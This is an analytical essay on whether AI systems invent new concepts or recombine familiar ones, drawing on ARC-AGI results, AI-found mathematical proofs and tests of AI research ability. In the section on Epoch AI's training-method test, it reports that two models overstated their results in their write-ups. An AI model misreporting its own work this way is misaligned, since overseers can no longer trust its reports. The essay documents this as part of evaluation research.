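The numbers attached to the words and signs are colours. The first line is a planned series of changes to the lengths of mechanisms 8 and 10. The second records where to click for each operation, so "14+" presumably lengthens mechanism 14. ARC Prize describes the notation as improvised algebra rather than a complete programming language, and found Astra's notes denser and more precise than other models'.

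The shorthand saves effort as a stored function does. Once Astra has defined "14+", it can use the term in a plan without describing the button again. But nearly all of the notation, including coordinates, lengths, plus and minus signs, and the word "rotate", was familiar to a model trained on a great deal of algebra and code. Only its application to this game was new. The notes are therefore good evidence that Astra builds a model of each game from familiar parts, but they do little to show that it forms concepts it could not have expressed before.

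In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run programs. It built new tools for each game, and in longer games these grew into small libraries. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a path, then others to handle fighting, predict the patrols' movements, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. These libraries resemble DreamCoder's, except that each was built for a single game. None of the published results show Astra using a tool or notation from one game to solve the next, so they don't show that its abstractions are useful beyond the game it created them for.

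Many of the best entries in the open competition in 2024 and 2025 retrained their networks on the test puzzles' own examples. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that works without this retraining. On the grids, several copies of an open language model independently write and test programs, and another process inspects and revises their answers. In the games, each copy tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when its working memory fills up. The system's scores on the competition's public leaderboards were 87.22% for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% for ARC-AGI-3.

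These scores show that a system can adapt to new puzzles without changing its weights in response to them. Some of its weights had been trained with reinforcement learning beforehand, so practice still mattered, but the system stored what it learned about a particular game in its files. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the 2026 prize for the best paper, took a similar approach. According to Faisal, they gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. Frieder warns against attributing the results to any one ingredient, since many design and training choices contributed.

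### How far a small stock of components goes

Frontier models are trained on so much text that they might already contain almost any component. By contrast, several researchers have built solvers that start with very little.

| Solver | What it starts with | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | An untrained network for each puzzle, with 76,000 parameters | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters, no general pretraining | 45% | 8% |
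| Vakde's transformer | A small untrained network and the ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written functions, no neural network | | 13% |
| An entry from 2026 | 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | | 36% |

(The solvers did not all face the same set of puzzles, so small differences mean little.)

The most extreme method, CompressARC by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network on each puzzle and discards it afterwards. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, in the hope that a short description that covers the demonstrations will contain the rule, which also determines the missing output. One puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. CompressARC cannot retrieve an old solution because it has never seen another puzzle, so at least a fifth of the puzzles it faced in the first version of ARC-AGI can be solved without a store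 of solutions. The network still starts with a bias, because its structure makes some rules easier to describe than others.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model starts with a guess at the answer and improves it in up to 16 rounds. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network trained in an hour and a half on the training puzzles and the demonstrations from the test puzzles. AlexNot, by Case and Danger, has no learned components. They wrote its functions and pattern-matchers by hand, and it uses evolutionary search to look for the program that best compresses the examples. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs less than a hundredth of a cent. The combination of AlexNot and NVARC's neural system scored 31.5%, compared with the 24% that had won NVARC the 2025 competition, which suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles.

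The three solvers with scores on both versions all lost about four fifths of their accuracy on the second. The second version uses the same kinds of concept as the first but mainly requires longer combinations of them. If a typical puzzle consisted of three steps, each as hard as a puzzle from the first version, the Tiny Recursive Model, which solved 45% of the first version, would solve 9% of the second. It solved 8%. CompressARC did slightly better than this calculation predicts, with 4% instead of 1%. The calculation is crude, partly because the designers also removed puzzles that suit brute force, but it fits the idea that the second version is hard because of the combining.

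Frontier models solve about 95% of those puzzles, far more than 4% or even 36%. They have more components, search better and have probably been trained on more puzzles of this kind. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributes, and sceptics worry about the extra training.

### Is reasoning tied to knowledge?

In December 2025, ARC Prize concluded that "current AI reasoning performance is tied to model knowledge". In its view, AI could reliably automate a type of task if the model knew enough about the field and its answers could be checked. ARC Prize found this dependence on knowledge strange, because human reasoning "is not bound to knowledge". If ARC Prize is right, a machine's apparent general reasoning is many separate skills, each tied to a field its developers had covered.

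People also draw on prior knowledge to solve new problems, so the contrast between them and machines is too strong. Chollet himself told Patel that nobody can build a program without building blocks, and children bring years of experience with objects and pictures to their first grid puzzle. A more defensible claim is that machines need much denser coverage of a field than people do before they can reason in it.

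There is good evidence that models' training data covers ARC puzzles densely. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with. A year later, ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids in which digits stood for colours. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour scheme. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

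*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can prepare for the hidden tasks without having seen them. The model invents puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on something close to almost any puzzle the benchmark's designers could think of, so it needs to adapt very little. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, by accident or on purpose, but does not know how much it helped.

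If models had become good at combining basic visual concepts in general, some of that ability should have carried over to the games, which rely on much the same concepts. For several models it did not:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |

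Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are almost level on the grids and 70 points apart on the games. The retrieval view predicts that scores will drop when familiar concepts appear in an unfamiliar form, and here they did. But the games also require exploring, setting goals and remembering what happened, and the standard harness made remembering harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, to 38%, with a better memory, so part of the drop had nothing to do with combining concepts. That score is still far below what the same family of models scored on the grids.

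Developers might since have covered the games in the same way as the grids. The private games use many mechanics that the public ones don't, so practising on the public set wouldn't help much. But a company could generate thousands of its own games, and OpenAI had about five months between the launch and the release of GPT-6. ARC Prize's account of Astra's results describes no check that would rule this out.

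Even if OpenAI did exactly that, Astra still had to discover the rules of 55 private games, and it did so in fewer moves than most people. Practice on other games could have taught it how to explore, what sorts of mechanic to expect and how to keep notes, but not what a particular button does in a game it had never seen. Chollet's formula would count all this practice as experience and give Astra a lower score for intelligence, but that would not mean Astra was retrieving solutions. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network raised the same issue on a small scale, since its training taught it to combine words it had only just learned.

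### What is new in a new puzzle

The puzzles are designed to contain new combinations but few new components. Vakde remarks that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, which is to be expected because the designers limited the tasks to core knowledge. In the games, they also excluded letters, numbers and pictures of real things, and they intended the difficulty to come from combining what the player has already learned.

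The designers also had a test for whether two games were different enough. They compared the length of a single program that solves both games with the combined length of two separate programs. If the single program was at least 50% shorter, they considered the games too similar. That threshold is lenient. Suppose each game needs a 100-line program and the two programs share 90 lines. A joint program then needs 110 lines, which is only 45% shorter than 200, so the games count as distinct even though 90% of each solution is the same. The designers also relied on their own judgement, and most pairs of games probably overlap much less. But a collection of games could pass this test with a modest set of shared parts.

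The way ARC Prize selects puzzles further limits their novelty. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public could finish it, and it aimed for sessions of around 20 minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, describes a similar human study for the second version, in which two to ten people attempted each task. If a puzzle required a concept that none of the testers had, the designers would have revised or dropped it unless two testers formed the concept within minutes. Children take more than a year to learn how counting works, so a puzzle that depended on that sort of conceptual change would never reach the test.

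Some puzzles require a little more than recombining known components. In ARC-AGI-2, a shape may act as a symbol whose meaning the solver must work out from the demonstrations, and many of the games have mechanics that no other game has. A person who learns that a small cross means "rotate" has learned a new fact about crosses but already had the idea of rotation.

How much of a puzzle or game is new also depends on the solver. CompressARC starts each puzzle with no learned concept of an object or a symmetry, so whatever it finds is new to it, though it then discards what it found. GPT-6 Astra was trained on text about objects, mazes, levers and guards, so it is hard to name a component of these games that would be new to it.

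The ARC-AGI results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can only retrieve solutions. They support the recombination view about as well as a test of this kind could, because models with fixed weights solved unfamiliar games by assembling known parts, and did better when they could keep what they had assembled. The results are barely relevant to Carey's claim that some concepts are not combinations of old ones, because a machine or person that could never form such a concept could still score 100%. ARC Prize is aiming its next version, ARC-AGI-4, at tasks that require new ideas, but the test will have the same limitation if it keeps only puzzles that untrained people can finish in one sitting.

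## AI discoveries as evidence

Unlike ARC puzzles, open problems in mathematics don't have to be solvable by untrained people. If a machine solves a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, it can't have looked up the answer. But it may have found the answer by combining known techniques in a new way, and only people who understand the proof can judge whether it did.

The earlier results were modest. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have reached any one of these results in a few months. It is harder to believe that an expert could have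 found the proofs that followed in the autumn of 2026 that quickly.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a puzzle about switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The goal is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Programmers had found many shortcuts, but the worst-case time still grew by a fixed factor with each extra switch. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case for *n* switches.

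OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic posted its own refutation within a day. Lance Fortnow gives the running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that matters little, it is

```
2^( C × n × log log n / √(log n) )
```

where *C* is a constant. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually beats 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for any fixed *c*. But it shrinks very slowly. With *C* set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 2<sup>16</sup> switches, 0.75 for 2<sup>64</sup> and 0.5 for 2<sup>256</sup>, which is about 10<sup>77</sup>. The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches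 or rules. Nobody will ever run it on such a puzzle, but the idea could still be new.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm turns the 3-SAT problem into a network of *K* nodes with an edge between every two. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its edges. For every way of filling in the strings, the algorithm has to multiply the nodes' numbers together, and then add up all the products. With three nodes, this amounts to multiplying three matrices and summing the diagonal of the result, for which fast methods already exist.

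Larger networks are difficult because both ends of an edge must agree on its string, so a program can't deal with one node and then forget about it. The algorithm replaces some of these agreement tests with sums of simpler terms, some of them negative. A much simpler identity, for two bits *x* and *y*, illustrates the principle:

```
[x = y]  =  ½ × ( 1 + s(x) × s(y) )      where s(0) = 1 and s(1) = −1
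```

The left side is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they aren't. On the right, *x* and *y* are in separate factors, so a program can handle each node separately, but there are now two terms instead of one. Anthropic's algorithm uses identities that cover several edges at once and produce fewer terms. It then merges groups of nodes, in whatever order suits each term, and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

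Each level of repetition squares the number of nodes and, in the best version, divides the exponent per bit by √2. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but raise the number of nodes to the fourth power. The exponent is proportional to 1/√(log *K*), which produces the square root in the running time.

### Known parts in a new arrangement

Much of this was familiar. The 92 references in Anthropic (2026), *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, include earlier work on networks of tables and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the 1840s. In the simplest case that Majdoddin analyses, four nodes sit at the corners of a square, and the algorithm applies the "eight-square identity" to the two diagonals. That identity is about 200 years old, and is a longer relative of

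```
(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²
```

Majdoddin asks whether the core method is new or is known methods in disguise. One established method writes the whole calculation as a sum of simple products. Another, called a contraction tree, joins the tables two at a time in a fixed order. Anthropic's algorithm combines the two by writing the calculation as a sum of networks and joining the tables in each network in its own order. With three nodes or fewer, the combination has no advantage. With four nodes and *N* possible strings per edge, each established method needs at least *N*<sup>4</sup> steps, while the combination needs about *N*<sup>3.93</sup>, assuming that two recent preprints on matrix multiplication are correct. For a thousand strings, the combination is about 1.6 times faster, ignoring constants.

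Together, two known methods do something that neither can do alone, which makes the result an excellent example of the recombination Chollet describes. But someone who thinks that new abstractions differ from recombinations only in how hard they are to find could also count it as a new abstraction, since experts had not found it in decades of work on 3-SAT. The result also helps with a few other problems. Majdoddin points out that it refutes a related hypothesis about satisfying as many rules as possible. Fortnow notes that it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

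Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. The o3 preview had used more than twice as many tokens on 100 grid puzzles. But people did much of the work of turning the algorithm into a concept that others could use. Majdoddin named the method Signed Network Sums and defined it exactly. Claude models developed the proofs in Majdoddin's paper, while Majdoddin chose the questions and the direction. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary refutation. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reprints Mazor and Pass's statement that the main ideas behind the "constructions and abstractions" were their own, though ChatGPT was invaluable in exploring definitions.

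OpenAI's proof needed even more work. Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the outside review. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, and the team rewrote the proof before its release. They plan to produce a version that people can follow throughout.

A badly written proof may still contain a new concept. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student he checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." The intuition existed, but Fortnow had not found it by checking the steps. Readers who check a machine's proof may also fail to find an intuition, and it is harder for them to learn whether the prover had one.

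The result made complexity theorists give up a belief, but they could keep the concepts in which they had stated it, whereas Carey's pupils had to replace their concept of heaviness. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. This hypothesis implies that no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent from *n* to, say, *n*<sup>0.99</sup>, and the new algorithms don't come close to that. Hundreds of results that had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis therefore survive with slightly different exponents.

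Majdoddin also found a limit to what rearranging these parts can achieve. In a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's, no choice of pieces gives an advantage on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2<sup>6,000</sup> switches. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class, but its constants are far too large to be useful. A practical algorithm of Anthropic's type would need a kind of piece that no known construction has. People who argue that new concepts are needed rarely have a proof that the old parts are insufficient, but this result provides one, at least for a specified set of parts.

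### Adding to zero and finding the shortest route

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* whole numbers add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. A faster method, which takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, is to sort the list and then, for each number, look for two others that cancel it, starting from both ends of the list and moving inwards. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Most specialists believed that the exponent could not be lowered below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for all-pairs shortest paths.

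On 5 October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published algorithms that lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. For a list of a million numbers, the exponent of 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring constants. Halving the number of steps would require a list of 2<sup>1,250</sup> numbers.

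The achievement was to show that the barrier could be broken, and how surprising that is depends on why people believed in it. Bill Gasarch had set out the reasons two years earlier in a document he published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on Computational Complexity, which he writes with Fortnow. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster method for 3SUM. For SAT, there is also a theorem that a fast method would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, but Gasarch knew of nothing comparable for 3SUM. The belief therefore rested largely on failed attempts, and people may not search very hard for something they think is impossible. A machine that does search could succeed without having any concept that they lacked.

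Proof length can help tell these cases apart. New concepts matter in mathematics partly because they shorten proofs that would otherwise be too long to write, so a short proof in existing terms suggests that the existing concepts were good enough and nobody had combined them in the right way. Scientific American quotes Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, on an AI proof of a well-known conjecture about graphs: "surprisingly, the proof is short".

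### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was anything but short. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which one can write either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over all primes:

```
1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...   =   product over primes p of  1 / (1 − 1/p^s)
```

This holds when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), this puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

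In August 2026, Claude had made progress on a related problem by raising the proportion of zeros known to lie on that line to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of Claude to check its work. But the number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to proving the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros don't change the percentage.

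On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to the zeta function. Alpöge released a four-page note and the proof, about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every check succeeded, including one by a second, independently written checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems.

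If Maynard was right, the November proof can't be a simple extension of the work from August. But it is too early to say whether its central idea is a new concept. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality (an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes) and two estimates that follow from published theorems. A new idea would most likely be in the main inequality. So far the guide has only reduced that inequality to 13 further statements in classical terms, and leaves their proofs to the Lean code.

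The great length of the first version isn't evidence of new concepts either. Sernau and colleagues shortened it more than 200-fold within days, so it must have contained a lot of repetition or many detours. Their version might show more clearly which definitions the proof depends on. Because Alpöge and Claude worked together, the proof is weaker evidence than the 3-SAT algorithm of what a machine can do by itself.

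### Answering questions that people asked

People had posed all these problems long before machines solved them, and ARC Prize sees this as the common thread. According to Faisal, ARC Prize concluded that AI showed in 2026 that it could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. In its view, the Riemann proof and an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow draw on the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

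But answering a question posed in existing concepts may require new ones. Mathematicians had long wondered which polynomial equations they could solve with a formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois found the answer in the 1830s by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions, and group theory grew out of that work. So the machines' solutions may contain new concepts even though people chose the problems. Specialists have so far analyzed the method in detail in only one of the three cases, the 3-SAT algorithm, and they found a new combination of old methods.

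Specialists have also been wrong about how far such methods would go. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that in 2022 he thought AI was still a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs. He had not imagined that it would be finding proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, but still thinks that settling whether P equals NP will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own. A machine could prove this prediction about new concepts wrong by finding those techniques.

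### Asking for a new training method

A more direct approach is to ask a model to invent something that people have recently invented but the model has not seen. The research group Epoch AI did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to find an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. The models could run experiments and spent thousands of dollars on them.

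OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, for example, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable's to 50.2. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Yet Fable 5's high score on ARC-AGI-2 shows that it assembled familiar parts very well when the puzzle was small and the examples showed what the rule had to do.

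This is the best direct evidence that current models are worse at inventing than at solving, but it covers only two models and one invention. The comparison is also less fair to the models than it appears. Human researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, so the models' attempts were compared with a success selected from an unknown number of human attempts.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and since they didn't have to invent anything, they must have had trouble carrying the method out. The same trouble may explain some of the shortfall of Sol and Fable 5, so the missing 85% and 98% can't be taken as a measure of missing invention. The newer models also show how quickly such a test expires, since it no longer measures invention once the method is in the training data.

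Research on training methods also differs from mathematics in the feedback a model gets. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a model can use each rejection to try again. An experiment on a training method costs money, and its result may be partly luck. A model that mistakes a lucky result for progress will continue in the wrong direction, and the overstated write-ups suggest that something like this may have happened. If so, better judgement about evidence might help as much as more original ideas.

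### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more ambitious test of the same kind. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. General relativity is known to be a great theory, and the model could not have read it.

Even if the model succeeded, people could disagree about how it had done so. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on a small scale. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein learned the geometry from a friend, Marcel Grossmann. A defender of recombination could say that the model had combined these pieces.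 Carey could reply that gravity is no longer a force in the new theory, which is a change of concept. But both would have to admit that a machine had produced a new theory, which many people doubt is possible.

Researchers have started to build models with this kind of cut-off, though most are much smaller than today's best models. One version of Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, learned from texts up to 1913. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English texts from before 1931. After seeing examples in its prompt, talkie could write a few very simple programs in Python, a language from 1991. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote one that shifted them back. This is a small but clear case of applying an old idea, reversing an operation, in a setting that none of the training texts described,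 though it is still far simpler than discovering general relativity.

The main difficulty is leakage of later knowledge into the training data. A scan of an old book may include a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Developers who use a modern model to train an old one to hold a conversation may also introduce modern ideas. People who question the model may do the same. For example, someone who tells it about Mercury's orbit and asks whether space might be curved has given it much of what Einstein had to work out.

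Strict filtering removes some of this but leaves even less of the scarce old text to learn from. A model that then fails may have been too weak to do physics at all. Case and Danger avoid text altogether. A version of their program AlexNot rediscovers known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements. It can't have taken the answers from text, but its designers chose to have it look for differential equations, the same kind of help that the BACON programs had received.

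Open problems avoid this leakage. No text contained the answer when Claude found its 3-SAT algorithm, so it in effect passed a cut-off test with the present as the cut-off date. But with an open problem, someone has already posed the question, and part of Einstein's achievement was deciding what to ask. To test for that ability without leakage, researchers would have to let a model propose a theory that nobody has thought of and then wait to see whether it is good.

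### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize hopes to measure invention in less time. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is aiming the test at the "invention gap", by which it means tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4's subject as open-ended innovation.

In the earlier versions, the designers knew the answer to every puzzle or how to win every game. This is a problem for a test of invention, because a solver whose idea differs from the designers' may be more inventive than one that finds theirs. Designers can avoid this by specifying what counts as success and leaving the method open, as Epoch AI did. But a solver with enough known methods and enough computing power may succeed without a new idea, and the score would not show whether it had explored a space of ideas or transformed it,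 a distinction Boden draws.

Researchers could also score an idea by how much it helps with other problems. Suppose a model works on 50 puzzles and may then write down ten new functions. A fresh copy of the model receives the functions and tries 50 different puzzles that the first copy wasn't given. If it solves 30 with the functions and 10 without them, the functions have captured something useful. The test's designers don't need to know in advance what the functions will be. A second fresh copy could receive the first model's complete solutions instead, to check whether those would help just as much.

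The designers would still have to choose the later puzzles. If they build the puzzles around a concept of their own, they fix the answer in advance, because functions that express that concept will score best. If they choose puzzles without a concept in mind, there may be nothing useful to discover. ARC Prize's rule that ordinary people must be able to finish each game would also be hard to apply to ideas that take people months or years to work out. The later puzzles could instead come from real problems that people run into after the model has submitted its functions. Nobody could have planned the answers to those problems, but the scores would take longer to arrive.

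## What follows for claims that AGI is near

Tests of invention are still to come, but two prominent people in the industry declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning between moves. According to Information Age, an Australian technology news site, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that if people later ask when AGI was created, the answer will be "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said he thought that the previous model, Astra or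 the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, left out the qualifications. On 6 September he wrote on X, "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI was already here. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman had asked him whether AI could start a technology business and make it worth $1 billion.

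The AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The response notes that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The evidence for that game, and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for, comes from earlier GPT models. Researchers had not directly tested Astra on several other proposed abilities.

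Astra's results on newer tests were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

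### What the inference needs

Suppose a machine can solve unfamiliar puzzles by recombining components it already has. To infer that it is close to general intelligence, one needs at least four more premises:

1. Its components cover what people need to learn and do.
2. Finding the right combination stays affordable as problems grow.
3. It keeps what it works out and can use it later.
4. It can find goals and problems of its own.

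ARC puzzles are a weak test of coverage, because their designers limited them to core knowledge. Outside the puzzles, the stock of components is clearly large. Brockman's best example is computer use. Earlier models needed a special connector for each piece of software, whereas Astra can look at the screen and use a mouse and keyboard as a person does. This general skill has replaced many special ones, and it also works with software that has no connector.

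AI models still have gaps in their abilities. Dwarkesh Patel remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures don't show what is missing, because a model that can't edit a video might lack a concept, see poorly, or have had too little practice with editing software. More training could fix the last two.

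A year earlier, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel had taken AI companies' methods as a sign that coverage was a problem. He observed that they were trying to build many separate skills into their models before release, and argued that there would be little point in this if a machine that learns like a person were close. The argument is suggestive, but a company that doesn't know when such a machine will arrive might reasonably train those skills anyway if they are useful now.

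The evidence on search is more encouraging. ARC Prize reports that, with the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest, while the cost of the run fell from $48,090 to $26,098. The cost fell because Astra thought longer before each move and needed fewer moves. We would expect this if the extra reasoning were choosing better combinations and not merely trying more of them.

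Games and proofs are favourable cases, though, because they give quicker and clearer feedback than other work. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. That is one anecdote about an older model, but if a person has to catch the mistakes, search can take up a lot of that person's time even when computing is cheap.

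### Keeping what it has learned

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it. If the model works something out later, the discovery is lost when the conversation ends unless the model writes it down. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience. Updating the weights after every task would be one way to achieve it, but a neural network trained this way may lose older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

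*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests this ability in professional work. More than 50 experts helped develop its tasks, each of which has five levels. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and revision raised completion by a median of just 5.3 percentage points. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

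The last two figures are weak evidence that agents fail to build on their experience, because a simpler explanation, a constant chance of passing each level, fits them almost as well. A system with a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would clear 46% of levels and complete all five 24% of the time. The figures therefore don't show that the system did worse as levels depended more on earlier ones. The small gain from feedback is better evidence of this failure, because it reflects what the systems did with new information about their work.

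*Continual Learning Exam* measures success at the end of each level. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) proposes a more detailed measurement. An agent works through a series of machine learning problems, running experiments on each within a fixed budget. The researchers separately measure how the agent's earlier work affects its starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result. An agent that copies its last solution may start ahead without having learned anything general. If it also explores more promising ideas on a new problem, it has probably kept something more useful than the solution.

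Brockman thinks it doesn't matter much whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad", a file for its notes. He told Stratechery that scratchpads had worked better than seemed reasonable, and that two years earlier people would have expected models to need far longer contexts instead. Astra won its games with fixed weights, which partly supports him, but each game was short and we don't know whether its notes from one would help in another.

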